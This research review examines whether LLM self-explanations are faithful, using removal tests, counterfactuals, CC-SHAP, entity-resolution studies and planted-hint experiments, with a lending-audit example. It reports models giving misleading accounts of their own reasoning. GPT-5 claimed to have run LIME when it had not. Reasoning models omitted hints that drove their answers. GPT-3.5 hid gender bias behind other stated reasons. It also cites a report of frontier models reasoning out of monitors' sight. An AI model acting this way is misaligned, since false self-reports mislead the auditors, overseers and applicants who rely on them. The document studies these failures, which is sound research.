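*Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models* (Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues, 2024) compares models' explanations of their own decisions with words that people marked as relevant to the task and with three methods that use the model's internal gradients or attention weights. Most studies lack this comparison. Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Llama 3 8B classified 200 food-recall notices by type of hazard and 200 film-review excerpts by sentiment, and each model then named the phrases that had most influenced it. For each kind of explanation, the researchers masked a fifth of the text at a time, starting from the most important words and then, in a separate run, from the least important.

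The phrases the models named resembled the human annotators' choices more than the internal methods' results did. The annotators' choices were also among the most faithful explanations in the removal test, even though the annotators did not know how these models worked. Randl and colleagues conclude that the faithfulness of the self-explanations comes from mimicking human assessment.

Their results also show how much a removal test depends on the model's answer to a blank input. Gemma-2B labelled every fully masked recall notice "biological", so the 30% of notices it had already put in that class could never flip. Gemma-7B chose "foreign bodies" for 92% of fully masked notices, and Llama 3 replied in 83% of cases that the text was missing. An LLM that rejects blank loan applications would create a similar problem, because its decisions would return to rejection as the record emptied, however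 good the explanation was. An analyst should therefore find out what the model does with an empty record before interpreting the curve.

In *Mind the Gap*, Randl and colleagues found the same gap between plausible and faithful explanations in models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, so the problem was not limited to very small models.

### Counterfactuals that fail to flip the decision

Both papers also tested counterfactuals. The 2024 paper has the share that changed the model's answer:

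| Model | Food recalls | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 11% | 39% |
| Gemma-7B | 41% | 95% |
| Llama 3 8B | 29% | 94% |

Some of the failures on food recalls came from the prompt, which did not name a target class. Llama 3 found the right word but replaced it with another hazard from the same class, such as "e. coli" for "salmonella". The Gemma models often put the word in bold instead of replacing it. When there are only two possible outcomes, as in a film review or a loan decision, the target is obvious, and the two larger models rarely failed.

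*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) tested ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models on sentiment and on whether one sentence follows from another. Model size had the strongest influence on the quality of the self-explanations, and larger models were substantially more likely to produce edits that changed their own predictions.

*Mind the Gap* offers a simple remedy. The model generates several counterfactuals with increased randomness, and the software keeps one that changes the decision. Randl and colleagues give a formula for the number of attempts needed. If attempts were independent and 29% succeeded, nine would give a 95% chance of at least one valid counterfactual. If only 11% succeeded, the same chance would require 26 attempts. In their experiments, the method was on average 16 times faster than SHAP.

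A counterfactual that passes this check is a tested fact about the model. But it is no longer evidence that the model can identify its own decision rule, because the software found the counterfactual by trial and error.

### Record matching with newer models

*Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (Teofili, Firmani and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of these comparisons. Entity resolution means deciding whether two records describe the same thing, such as whether "Nikon D850, Full-frame CMOS" and "Nikon D750, CMOS" are the same camera. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.1 8B made these decisions on ten datasets. In the same response as each decision, the model scored how much every feature contributed and proposed a change that would reverse the decision.

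Banks do a similar task when they match applicants to credit files, look for duplicate accounts and compare names with sanctions lists. A false match could put a stranger's defaults on an applicant's file, and a missed one could let a sanctioned person open an account. A compliance officer who clears an alert because the model wrote that the dates of birth differ is assuming that the dates drove the decision. The study did not test any of these banking tasks. Nine of its ten datasets describe things such as cameras, restaurants and car parts, so error rates for people could be quite different. The tenth, FakER, is an artificial stress test with 105 fields per record, some of them personal names and addresses.

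The researchers compared the self-explanations with two attribution methods designed for record matching. *Lemon* is a variant of LIME. *CERTA* looks for a third record that would flip the decision if it replaced one of the original two. It copies values from the third record into the one it would replace until the decision flips, repeats this with many such records, and scores each field by how often changing it was necessary for a flip.

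To test a ranking, Teofili and colleagues removed between 10% and 90% of the features, starting with the most important, and measured the model's F1 score, which is high only if the model finds most of the true matches and declares few false ones. The table shows the average area under the removal curve across the ten datasets, with whole fields as features. It includes Ellmer, a hybrid method they introduce.

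| Source of the ranking | GPT-5 | Llama 3.1 8B | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-explanation, plain prompt | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| Self-explanation, chain of thought | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.23 |
| Self-explanation, ten worked examples | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| Lemon | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| CERTA | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Ellmer with Lemon | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Ellmer with CERTA | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.05 |

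Self-explanations ranged from 0.15 to 0.32, while both attribution methods stayed below 0.1. The differences were statistically significant in every pairing. When the features were single words, self-explanations did slightly better but still worse than the attribution methods.

A few extreme results inflate the averages. The 0.32 average for Llama includes a 0.90 on the restaurant dataset, where the other two prompts gave 0.10 and 0.04. Including FakER raises almost every average, even for the attribution methods (Lemon scored 0.35 there with GPT-5). Without FakER, GPT-5 with worked examples averages 0.09, compared with 0.05 for Lemon and 0.01 for CERTA, so the gap between the best self-explanations and Lemon is fairly small on ordinary records.

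The published tables also contain duplicated numbers. For the attribution methods and Ellmer, all 40 of Llama's results for whole fields reappear as its results for single words, and all 40 of Claude's results for whole fields are identical to GPT-5's results for single words. Some of these numbers are probably copying errors. In the two sets of results without duplicates, self-explanations scored higher than Lemon and CERTA. For GPT-5 with whole fields, they scored 0.15 to 0.24, against 0.08 for Lemon and 0.03 for CERTA. For Claude with single words, they scored 0.13 to 0.19, against 0.06 and 0.03.

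Counterfactuals did better than feature scores. When the models changed whole fields, an average of 71% to 83% of their proposed changes reversed the decision. However, the table has identical values for GPT-5 and Llama on every dataset, and the text gives a minimum of 63%, which is lower than any average in the table, so Llama's true figures may be lower. CERTA's counterfactuals were 100% valid, but CERTA changes a record until the decision flips, while the models had one attempt and couldn't check it.

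### Changing the prompt changes the reasons

The same model often ranked the fields differently under different prompts. The average Kendall correlation between pairs of prompts was 0.61 to 0.66 for GPT-5, 0.29 to 0.66 for Llama and 0.31 to 0.37 for Claude. For Claude, this means about a third of field pairs changed order from one prompt to another. Noise is an unlikely cause, because the models' randomness was set to its minimum and repeated runs varied little.

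Some of this instability may be legitimate. If a prompt is in effect part of the model, as Huang and colleagues argue, then reasoning step by step could change which fields the decision depends on, and a faithful explanation would change too. Teofili and colleagues could have tested this by comparing CERTA's rankings across the same three prompts. If CERTA's rankings stayed the same while the stated rankings changed, the instability would be in the explanations.

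Worked examples helped GPT-5 and Llama, but Claude improved significantly in only two of 12 comparisons between prompts. It is unclear what the models learned from the examples. When Huang and colleagues gave ChatGPT worked examples, it copied scores from them, giving "the" the same value to three decimal places. In record matching, copying might still improve the removal score if the examples show that names and part numbers usually matter.

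The models' reasons also changed depending on whether the features were single words or whole fields. Their scores for whole fields had almost no correlation with the averages of their scores for the words in those fields. CERTA's scores at the two levels were also only weakly correlated, which weakens this evidence against self-explanations. In the preprint, CERTA's average correlation was 0.15 for GPT-5, 0.21 for Llama and 0.35 for Claude.

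### Descriptions of a method the model did not run

The preprint also contains an experiment that is missing from the published paper. After each model explained a decision, Teofili and colleagues asked it to describe precisely how it calculated its scores. They collected 20 answers per model.

GPT-5 most often answered that it had run LIME, and gave the formulas for weighting altered records and fitting a linear equation to them. It had not run LIME, which requires the model's decisions on many altered records, because it had produced its decision and scores in a single response. In several answers, it described the values as "illustrative placeholders" or said they came from a rule of thumb.

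Claude described a simpler rule inspired by LIME and stated that it had not run the full algorithm. Under this rule, fields where the records differed got positive scores, fields where they agreed got negative scores, and general knowledge of the subject determined the size of each score. Claude gave this account in all 20 cases. Llama's answers varied from record to record and included word similarity, shared words and scores of zero for everything.

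The researchers treat Claude's account as the most transparent, but it is also a self-explanation and could be consistent without being true. They could have checked it by applying the stated rule to the records and comparing the results with Claude's scores. They also call the failure to run a proper procedure a root cause of unreliable explanations, which goes beyond the evidence because a model might give accurate scores without running LIME. GPT-5's answers are the more immediate concern for an auditor. A validation file that records "feature importance calculated with LIME" based only on the model's claim would be false, and the formulas would make it look credible.

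### Two results that need caution

Teofili and colleagues report that Claude's explanations were much less faithful when its decision was wrong. The area under the curve, which is lower for more faithful explanations, was 0.47 higher for incorrect decisions than for correct ones with the plain prompt, 0.48 higher with chain of thought and 0.09 higher with worked examples. The gap was at most 0.05 for GPT-5 and Llama, and about zero for the attribution methods. This looks like a serious weakness in Claude's explanations, because reviewers would want them to be most reliable when the model is wrong.

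But the measure may not support that reading. F1 compares decisions with the correct answers. In a group that contains only wrong decisions, F1 starts at zero and rises only when removing the named features corrects a decision. A larger area would then suggest that the named features had caused the errors, which is what a faithful explanation should identify. The paper does not specify whether the researchers used a reference other than the correct answers for this comparison. Counting how often each removal changed the model's own decision, right or wrong, would avoid the problem.

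The other doubtful result is about whether a model's two kinds of self-explanation agree. The researchers measured agreement as the share of the total feature score that belonged to the fields the model's own counterfactual changed. According to the paper's text, agreement was higher for Claude than for GPT-5, and worked examples improved it for Claude and worsened it for GPT-5. The table shows the opposite on both points. Agreement there is 72% to 78% for GPT-5, rising with worked examples, and 28% to 43% for Claude, falling with them. Swapping the two column headings would remove the conflict. The preprint and the published version print the same numbers, so they aren't a reliable basis for ranking the two models.

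Llama's agreement was low either way, at 6% to 34%. But whichever model scored 72% to 78% was more consistent on this measure than CERTA, which scored 45% to 50%, so the paper's claim that attribution methods are more coherent does not always hold. This agreement is also weak evidence of faithfulness. In the preprint, both GPT-5 and Claude described using their own scores to build the counterfactual, editing the highest-scoring field first. The scores and the counterfactual would then agree even if the scores were wrong.

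### Ellmer: using stated reasons as a shortlist

Ellmer reduces the number of LLM calls that an attribution method needs by using self-explanations to decide which features to test:

1. The model explains its decision under each of the three prompts.
2. The software takes the top features from each explanation and keeps those that appear most often. The shortlist starts at half the fields, or five words when the features are single words.
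3. If the features on the shortlist have a combined score below 0.5, the software lengthens it.
4. An attribution method such as CERTA or Lemon then tests only the features on the shortlist.

Ellmer's areas were within 0.02 of those of the full methods on average, though the full methods kept a small but statistically significant advantage. The paper's abstract gives the saving as up to a factor of 10, while the results section reports that Ellmer used 10 to 100 times fewer tokens.

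This suggests that self-explanations contain useful information even when they rank features poorly, because the features that matter usually appear somewhere near the top. A control using randomly chosen shortlists would strengthen the point, but the paper lacks one. A random half of the fields will often include the important ones, whereas five random words from the 200 or so in a camera record rarely will, so the word-level results are better evidence.

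Ellmer suits routine explanations better than audits because it never tests features missing from the model's shortlist, and an auditor may need to find one of those. If card utilisation is missing from the stated reasons of the lender's LLM, a shortlist built from those reasons could leave it out of the attributions as well. In their test on client records, Pawar and colleagues found that unnamed fields often mattered more than named ones. An auditor could add a random sample of unnamed features to the shortlist, which would take a few extra calls.

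### Do removal tests favour attribution methods?

Occlusion, LIME, SHAP and CERTA all calculate importance by removing or replacing features and observing the output, so a test that also removes features will tend to favor them. Zhou and Shah prove that occlusion always gets the best possible score on two such tests, because it defines importance as the effect of removing a feature alone. One test measures whether removing the top feature flips the decision, and the other measures how well a method ranks features by the effect of removing each one alone.

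They then searched directly for the ranking with the best combination of comprehensiveness and sufficiency. On the RoBERTa model, this ranking had a comprehensiveness of 0.740, ahead of LIME (0.682), SHAP (0.612), integrated gradients (0.525) and occlusion (0.509). They argue that if a removal score measures the quality of an explanation, there is little reason to use any method other than a search for the best score. The advantage of using removals has limits, however, since occlusion consists entirely of removals but scored slightly below integrated gradients, which uses the network's gradients instead.

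Removal tests, like attribution methods, rely on inputs that look unlike the training data. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, point out that the model has not learned how to treat such inputs, so its output depends partly on arbitrary factors such as the random numbers used to start its training. Their solution is to include texts with missing words in the training data, which lowered accuracy by 0.7 percentage points on average. A lender that uses a commercial LLM through a prompt usually can't change the training data, but it can replace values with realistic ones instead of deleting them.

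Hase and colleagues also compared explanation methods, including LIME and integrated gradients, on six text datasets, giving each the same computing budget. Only their own search method consistently beat *random search*, which tries random sets of words and keeps the one with the best removal score. A good removal score can therefore come from trying many removals, with no particular insight into the model.

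For the record-matching study, these objections weaken the case for the attribution methods more than they help the self-explanations. CERTA's perfect validity results from its design, and its tiny areas under the curve partly do too, so neither shows that CERTA describes how an LLM reasons. But the self-explanations' scores don't depend on how CERTA works. The models had to score how much each field contributed to the decision, and the attribution methods found other fields whose removal had a larger effect. However the researchers found those fields, their existence means that the stated rankings were often wrong about the effect of removal. The size of the gap between the self-explanations and the attribution methods is much less certain.

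Without a random order for comparison, it is also unclear how bad 0.15 to 0.32 is. A model that answers "no match" whenever much of a record is missing gets an F1 of zero on those records, whatever the order of removal. Random orders might therefore produce fairly low areas too, so the self-explanations could be much better than chance or hardly better.

A lender can add this baseline with relatively few calls to the LLM. One removal curve for a loan with 21 features takes at most 22 calls, and 20 random orders add about 400, fewer than AlMarri and colleagues estimated for SHAP on a single loan. The lender can also reduce the built-in advantage by testing with a change that the attribution method did not use. If SHAP replaced missing values with averages from the background data, for example, the test could change only utilisation, from 92% to 40%. Experiments that plant a known cause in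 the input avoid the problem, because the researchers know the right answer before they ask for an explanation.

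## Comparing the inputs behind the answer with the inputs behind the explanation

The tests described so far use the features that an explanation names. Researchers can also measure how much each word in the prompt influenced the explanation, whichever features it names. For the refused applicant, an analyst would calculate one set of attributions for her score and another for the sentence about her debt-to-income ratio. If card utilisation had a large effect on the score but almost none on the sentence, the two had different causes.

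*Attributional self-consistency* is the similarity between the input attributions for a model's answer and those for its explanation. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2023) introduced CC-SHAP to measure it.

### CC-SHAP step by step

The method treats each token of the input as a feature and works as follows:

1. Estimate the Shapley value φⱼ of every input token j, with the probability of the answer as the output to attribute. For an input of 100 tokens, the software samples only about 201 subsets.
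2. Convert these values to ratios by dividing each one by the sum of their absolute values: rⱼ = φⱼ / Σᵢ |φᵢ|. A token that made the answer less likely keeps its negative sign.
3. Ask the model why it gave that answer, and repeat the first two steps for every token of the explanation. The prompt now also contains the answer and the question "why", but the comparison uses only the tokens of the original input.
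4. Average each input token's ratios over the T tokens of the explanation: cⱼ = (1/T) Σₜ rⱼᵗ.
5. Subtract the cosine distance between the two sets of ratios from 1. Cosine distance is 1 minus cosine similarity, so the result is simply the cosine similarity. It runs from −1 to 1.

Suppose a prompt describes another invented applicant in three words: "indebted, salaried, overdrawn". The model answers "Refuse" and gives the reason "Heavy debts".

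| | indebted | salaried | overdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values for "Refuse" | +0.10 | −0.05 | +0.25 |
| **Ratios for the answer** | **+0.25** | **−0.125** | **+0.625** |
| Shapley values for "Heavy" | +0.12 | 0 | +0.08 |
| Ratios for "Heavy" | +0.60 | 0 | +0.40 |
| Shapley values for "debts" | +0.45 | +0.05 | 0 |
| Ratios for "debts" | +0.90 | +0.10 | 0 |
| **Average for the explanation** | **+0.75** | **+0.05** | **+0.20** |

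The cosine similarity of the two bold rows is 0.58, well below 1, because the answer depended mostly on "overdrawn" and the explanation mostly on "indebted".

Converting to ratios gives every word of the explanation equal weight. Without this step, "debts" would dominate the average and the score would be 0.47. But the conversion also gives full weight to filler words such as "the", and it hides how much the answer depended on the input. If the Shapley values for "Refuse" were a hundred times smaller, the ratios would be the same, although the applicant's details would barely affect the answer. This could happen in practice. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that an LLM may keep predicting a sentiment even after every word expressing that sentiment is removed, because it relies on knowledge from training.

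A more serious limitation is that CC-SHAP does not use the meaning of the explanation, so a high score cannot show that the stated reason is right. Suppose the model had written the same two words mainly because of "overdrawn", with average ratios of +0.20, −0.10 and +0.70. The score would rise to 0.99, but the explanation would still tell the applicant that her debts were the problem and would not mention her overdraft.

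### Results on 11 open models

Parcalabescu and Frank tested GPT-2 and ten models from the Llama 2, Mistral and Falcon families. Five of the ten were base models, and five were chat versions trained further to follow instructions. The five tasks had 100 questions each and included judging whether one sentence follows from another and which of two statements defies common sense. They used open models partly because the method needs token probabilities, which commercial providers often withhold. Each example took about four minutes, so a sample of 250 loans would take about 17 hours.

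When the models explained their answers afterwards, average scores ranged from −0.27 to 0.26, so even the best results showed only weak similarity. The chat version scored higher than its base model in 22 of the 25 comparisons, although some of the differences were only about 0.01. Parcalabescu and Frank found no trend with model size between 7 and 40 billion parameters.

The CC-SHAP paper also reports results from seven earlier tests on the same models and questions. Most of these tests edit the input or the model's written reasoning and check whether the output changes as it should. Results varied widely by test. On one task, the share of Llama 2 7B's explanations that passed ranged from 1% to 65%. GPT-2 often scored exactly 0% or 100% because its answers hardly changed in response to the edits. CC-SHAP avoids this problem, and its results varied much less between repeated runs.

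CC-SHAP agreed most often with a test that inserts a word into the input and, if the answer changes, checks whether the explanation mentions that word. Across individual questions, the correlation between the two was 0.20 or higher in only 9 of 55 combinations of model and task, and −0.20 or lower in two. With 100 questions, 0.20 is roughly the threshold for statistical significance. Two reviewers who relied on different tests would therefore flag largely different explanations.

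Newer models have produced much higher scores. *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (Wang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) applied CC-SHAP to six Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models that reasoned step by step before answering. On the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, the models scored between 0.74 and 0.88, while the highest score for step-by-step explanations in 2023 was 0.18. The models may have improved, but such a large jump could also come from differences in prompts or software. Rerunning the older models in the new setup would help separate these causes.

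On ECQA, a set of common-sense questions, CC-SHAP scores ranged from 0.04 for Qwen2.5-7B to 0.95 for Llama 3 8B. The order of these two models reversed on a second test, which plants a misleading cue in the prompt and checks whether the explanation mentions its influence. Llama 3 8B had the lowest pass rate of the six models, at 62%, while Qwen2.5-7B passed 87% of the time. Wang and colleagues conclude that larger models tend to be more faithful. Their CC-SHAP results support this for Qwen on ECQA, where the score rises steadily with size, but Llama 3 70B scored no higher than Llama 3 8B on any of the three tasks.

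They also measured the effect of *quantization*, which stores a model's parameters with less precision to make it cheaper to run. The average drop was small (0.05), but one 4-bit version of Llama 3 70B fell from 0.74 to 0.28. A lender that validates a full-precision model and then deploys a quantized version should therefore repeat the test on that version.

### Why consistency is not faithfulness

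Parcalabescu and Frank argue that CC-SHAP and all the earlier tests measure *self-consistency*, meaning whether a model's outputs fit together, rather than faithfulness. Faithfulness concerns the process inside the model, and a model might use different internal pathways to produce its answer and its explanation. The outputs could still agree by coincidence or because training had made them consistent.

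They compare the tests to a police interrogation, in which a contradiction can expose a suspect, but a consistent story may mean only that the officer has not yet asked the right question. They think a proper test would work like a lie detector and use internal signals that are hard to suppress. They add that even with full access to a model's parameters, nobody knows how much the pathways behind the answer and the explanation could differ before the explanation stopped being faithful.

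CC-SHAP gets closer to the model's workings than tests that compare only finished answers, because it measures how much each input token influences the output. But like SHAP itself, it provides evidence only about the model's behaviour.

### When an explanation should draw on other words

Parcalabescu and Frank treat similar attributions for the answer and the explanation as a necessary condition for faithfulness, which seems too strict because explaining a decision is a different task from making it. Suppose a loan officer asks whether income affected the refusal, and the model correctly replies, "No, her income made no difference." The word "income" in the record must influence that reply, although it didn't influence the score. In this case, a faithful explanation requires the two sets of attributions to differ.

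An explanation may also need details that the decision did not need. A useful reply to the applicant might mention that she wants $12,000 for a wedding, so that she knows which application it concerns. If the answer is a single letter in a multiple-choice test, its probability may depend on the layout of the options, which a sensible explanation would leave out. The model also writes its explanation with the answer already in the prompt, so it can base part of the explanation on the answer instead of the record.

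In later work, Parcalabescu and Frank found that models that process both images and text were less self-consistent than text-only models. The image mattered more to the explanation than to the answer. That might be a sign of unfaithfulness, but describing a picture may require more visual detail than choosing an answer to a question about it.

A low score is therefore a reason to check which tokens account for the difference. If utilisation drove the model's answer but had no effect on an explanation that claims to give the main reason, the reviewer has found a problem. If the difference comes from the applicant's name or the purpose of the loan, it may be harmless.

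### Checks on the measure itself

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, tested whether such measures can recognise a correct explanation. They gave two copies of a model different false facts, for example that Rihanna is a researcher or a lawyer. Both copies should answer "no" when asked whether she is a singer, but for different reasons. For each copy, a good measure should score the explanation that matches the fact that copy was given higher than the one that doesn't.

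For explanations written after the answer, CC-SHAP was correct on 35% to 90% of pairs, depending on the model and task. It beat the 50% expected from guessing in five of eight cases. The lowest and highest figures are the least reliable, because both came from a task where attempts to make the model adopt false facts often failed. The two pass-or-fail tests were correct on at most 8% of pairs, but Zaman and Srivastava counted ties as failures, and ties are common when a test can only pass or fail each explanation.

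SHAP may be part of the problem. Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2024) replace it with *activation patching* in *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations*. They run the model on the original input and on a version with a few key words changed. They then copy one internal state from the first run into the second and record how far the original output recovers. They repeat this for each position and layer to produce one map for the answer and another for the explanation, and compare the two maps by cosine similarity, the measure CC-SHAP also uses.

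The two methods gave very different results for Google's Gemma 2 chat models on common-sense questions. CC-SHAP fell from 0.89 for the 9-billion-parameter model to 0.15 for the 27-billion one, while the patching score was almost the same for both (0.39 and 0.37). In a separate check, Yeo and colleagues changed a few words to turn an illogical statement into a logical one, which reversed the model's answer. SHAP rated those words above the rest in only 12% of the altered statements, compared with nearly 95% for patching. Yeo and colleagues attribute SHAP's low figure to the unnatural text it creates by masking words. However, the check favours patching because patching measures importance by undoing those same changes. Patching also requires access to the model's internal states, which a lender using a commercial LLM will not have.

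### 428,000 explanations

CC-SHAP is too slow for large studies, so Admoni and colleagues switched to faster attribution methods. Their *Post-hoc Self-Consistency Bank* contains more than 85,000 decisions and 428,000 explanations from Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B on four sets of multiple-choice questions about science and common sense. Each model explained each answer five times, with some randomness to vary the wording.

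They calculated attributions with LIME, using 500 altered copies of each input, and with *layer integrated gradients*, which applies integrated gradients to one of the network's layers. Both methods attributed the log-probability of the whole answer or explanation, whereas CC-SHAP averages over separate tokens. Sarpong and Commey list the choice of which output to attribute as one of the unsolved problems in attribution for LLMs.

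These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B on ECQA:

| Similarity between answer and explanation | LIME | Layer integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman, average | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Spearman, worst of five explanations | 0.05 | 0.34 |
| Spearman, best of five explanations | 0.32 | 0.49 |
| Cosine, average | 0.08 | 0.02 |

The model looks much more consistent under integrated gradients than under LIME when consistency is measured by Spearman correlation, but the order reverses with cosine similarity. The researchers ran the two methods on slightly different software versions of the model, with accuracies of 71% and 67%, but that is unlikely to explain such a gap. A figure for a model's self-consistency therefore means little without the attribution method and similarity measure used to calculate it.

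Self-consistency was also unrelated to accuracy. Average Spearman correlations for right and wrong answers differed by at most 0.011 on any dataset, and the direction of the difference varied. A reviewer could not use the self-consistency score to find loans the model had misjudged.

Admoni and colleagues then checked whether the two methods ranked the same explanations highest. Across 10,880 ECQA questions, LIME and integrated gradients ranked the same explanation first out of five about 20% of the time, and their top threes overlapped by about 60%. The researchers call this moderate agreement, but random rankings of five explanations would produce the same two figures. On this evidence, LIME's top-ranked explanation is almost no help in predicting which one integrated gradients will rank first.

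The rankings could be unrelated because the methods measure different things, or because one or both rankings are mostly noise. Rerunning LIME with new random copies would help settle this. If its second ranking also matched the first only 20% of the time, the choice of "best" explanation would be due to chance in the sampling.

### Training a model to agree with itself

Admoni and colleagues also used these rankings for training. For each question, they treated the explanation with the highest Spearman correlation as preferred and the one with the lowest as rejected. They then applied *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains a model to make the preferred text more likely relative to the rejected text. For comparison, they trained another copy by plain fine-tuning, using only the preferred explanations.

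The table gives LIME results for Llama 3.1 8B on ECQA. In the middle column, the original model answers and the trained copy explains.

| Training | Agreement, trained model does both | Agreement, trained model only explains | Accuracy of trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.182 | 0.182 | 70.3% |
| DPO | 0.206 | 0.202 | 69.7% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 0.107 | 0.114 | 71.5% |

DPO raised average agreement by 13%, while plain fine-tuning lowered it by 41%. Admoni and colleagues conclude that the model has to learn from the contrast between better and worse explanations. DPO's absolute gain was small, at 0.024. It was largest for the worst explanation in each set of five, where the correlation rose from 0.050 to 0.079. Models trained on one set of questions also improved by 10% to 14% on others. For Qwen2.5-7B, however, the score for the worst explanations rose only from 0.1083 to 0.1087,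 which is too little to support the paper's suggestion that the method works across model families.

The middle column matters to a lender that wants better explanations without changing its scoring model. For Llama 3.1 8B, most of the gain in agreement remained when the trained model explained the original model's answers. For the smaller Llama 3.2 3B, nearly all of it disappeared. Agreement rose from 0.225 to 0.247 when the trained model both answered and explained, but only to 0.227 when it explained the original model's answers.

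### Truer explanations, or a better score?

The gains did not carry over to other attribution methods. When Admoni and colleagues trained models on integrated gradients and tested them with LIME, no average Spearman correlation changed by more than 0.005. If training had taught the models to report the real reasons for their answers, LIME should have shown at least some of the improvement. The models may instead have learned to produce text that scores well under integrated gradients.

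Admoni and colleagues reject this explanation. They trained the models only on Spearman correlation, but cosine similarity also improved, in one case by 93%. They argue that a measure not used in training should have got worse if the models had been exploiting noise in the attribution method. In their view, self-consistency has several dimensions, each attribution method captures a different one, and users should choose the method whose assumptions suit their purpose.

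The cosine result only weakly supports this, because both measures use the same attributions. An explanation whose LIME scores are closer to the answer's will tend to do better on both measures, whether or not it describes the decision better. The 93% improvement was also small in absolute terms, from about 0.01 to 0.02.

The model's improvement on new questions is some evidence that the ranking is not pure noise, because training on a random ranking would not produce it. But the model may have learned something superficial, such as repeating more of the question's wording, which might bring the explanation's attributions closer to those of the answer. Three annotators found explanations about equally plausible before and after training (2.92 and 2.88 out of 3), and accuracy on a test of common misconceptions changed by less than one percentage point. These results suggest that training did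 no harm, but they do not measure whether the explanations became more faithful. A removal test on explanations from before and after training would be more informative.

Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, used a training signal that depends on what the explanation says. They inserted a word or phrase into a question and checked whether the model's answer changed. They rewarded the model for mentioning the insertion in its explanation when the insertion had changed the answer, and for leaving it out when it had not. The correlation between an insertion's influence on the answer and its mention in the explanation rose from near zero to as much as 0.66, and to 0.69 on a dataset they had kept out of training. They also looked for shortcuts, such as very short explanations or ones that copied the prompt, and concluded that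 these did not account for the gains.

A model can apparently recognise an influence without reporting it. Cheah and colleagues used plain fine-tuning to train models to predict whether an insertion would change their answer, but the models still did not mention influential insertions in their explanations. Directly rewarding disclosure fixed this, though mostly for the type of insertion used in training. Llama 3.1 8B showed some transfer from random words to phrases that hint at the user's opinion, but not in the other direction. Qwen3-8B showed no comparable transfer. A lender therefore could not assume that a model trained to disclose inserted words would also disclose its reliance on card utilisation.

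## Experiments in which the true cause is known

Attribution methods estimate what influenced a decision, so when a self-explanation disagrees with them, the error may be in the estimate. Some experiments reduce this problem by controlling the cause. If researchers add a hint to a question and the model's answer changes to match it, they know why the answer changed without needing SHAP, and can check whether the explanation mentions the hint. Other experiments control the cause by editing a single fact in a question or training a model to follow randomly chosen preferences.

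### Hints planted in the prompt

Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They added a biasing feature to the prompt, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The models' answers shifted towards the bias, but their step-by-step reasoning did not mention it (recounted in Young 2026, *Lie to Me*).

In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied the test to *reasoning models*, which developers train to write long chains of thought before answering. They added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions and looked at the cases where the hint had influenced the answer. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* reports that the reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so a reviewer should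 not take length as a sign of completeness.

Young repeated the test on 12 open models. Each answered 498 questions without a hint and then with each of the six kinds of hint. The hints changed about 29% of the answers. When a hint changed the answer, the model's reasoning acknowledged it between 39.7% of the time (ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash) and 89.9% of the time (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale). This rate depended more on the model's family and training method than on its size.

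These rates are less exact than they look. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, three automatic classifiers disagreed about the reasoning texts from which the rates come. For hints in which the user suggests an answer, agreement between classifiers was as low as a kappa of 0.06, barely better than chance.

Young also searched for key phrases and found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young interprets the gap as suppression, but the final answers may omit the hint because they are short. A key phrase also does not prove that the reasoning credits the hint with any influence. Whatever the cause of the gap, a lender that files only the final answer probably keeps the less complete record.

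A model's rate of disclosure can vary across experiments and types of cue. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that DeepSeek-R1 described a cue's influence 59% of the time, compared with the 39% that Anthropic found. A DeepSeek model without reasoning training did so 7% of the time. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers of 445 logic puzzles, in which R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

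Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints, as *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found on standard test questions. Reasoning models were more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, reports that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, so the written chain of thought is becoming a less complete record of their reasoning.

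Planted hints will also become less useful as a test as models improve. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* argues that stronger models are misled by them less often, which leaves researchers with fewer changed answers to examine. The test also detects only whether an explanation omits the hint, so an explanation that mentions it could still be wrong about everything else.

### Editing one fact at a time

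In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) measure how much facts already in the question influence a model's answer. In one example, GPT-3.5 compares two applicants for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman. In 100 trials, it chose the woman 74% of the time. When the researchers swapped the genders and left everything else the same, it chose the 54-year-old, now described as a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited skills, personality and age, but never gender.

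The method compares two numbers for each *concept*, such as the applicants' genders or ages. The *causal effect* (CE) is how much the model's answers change when the concept changes:

CE = (1/K) Σₖ D(Pₖ ‖ P₀), with D(Pₖ ‖ P₀) = Σ_y Pₖ(y) ln[Pₖ(y) / P₀(y)]

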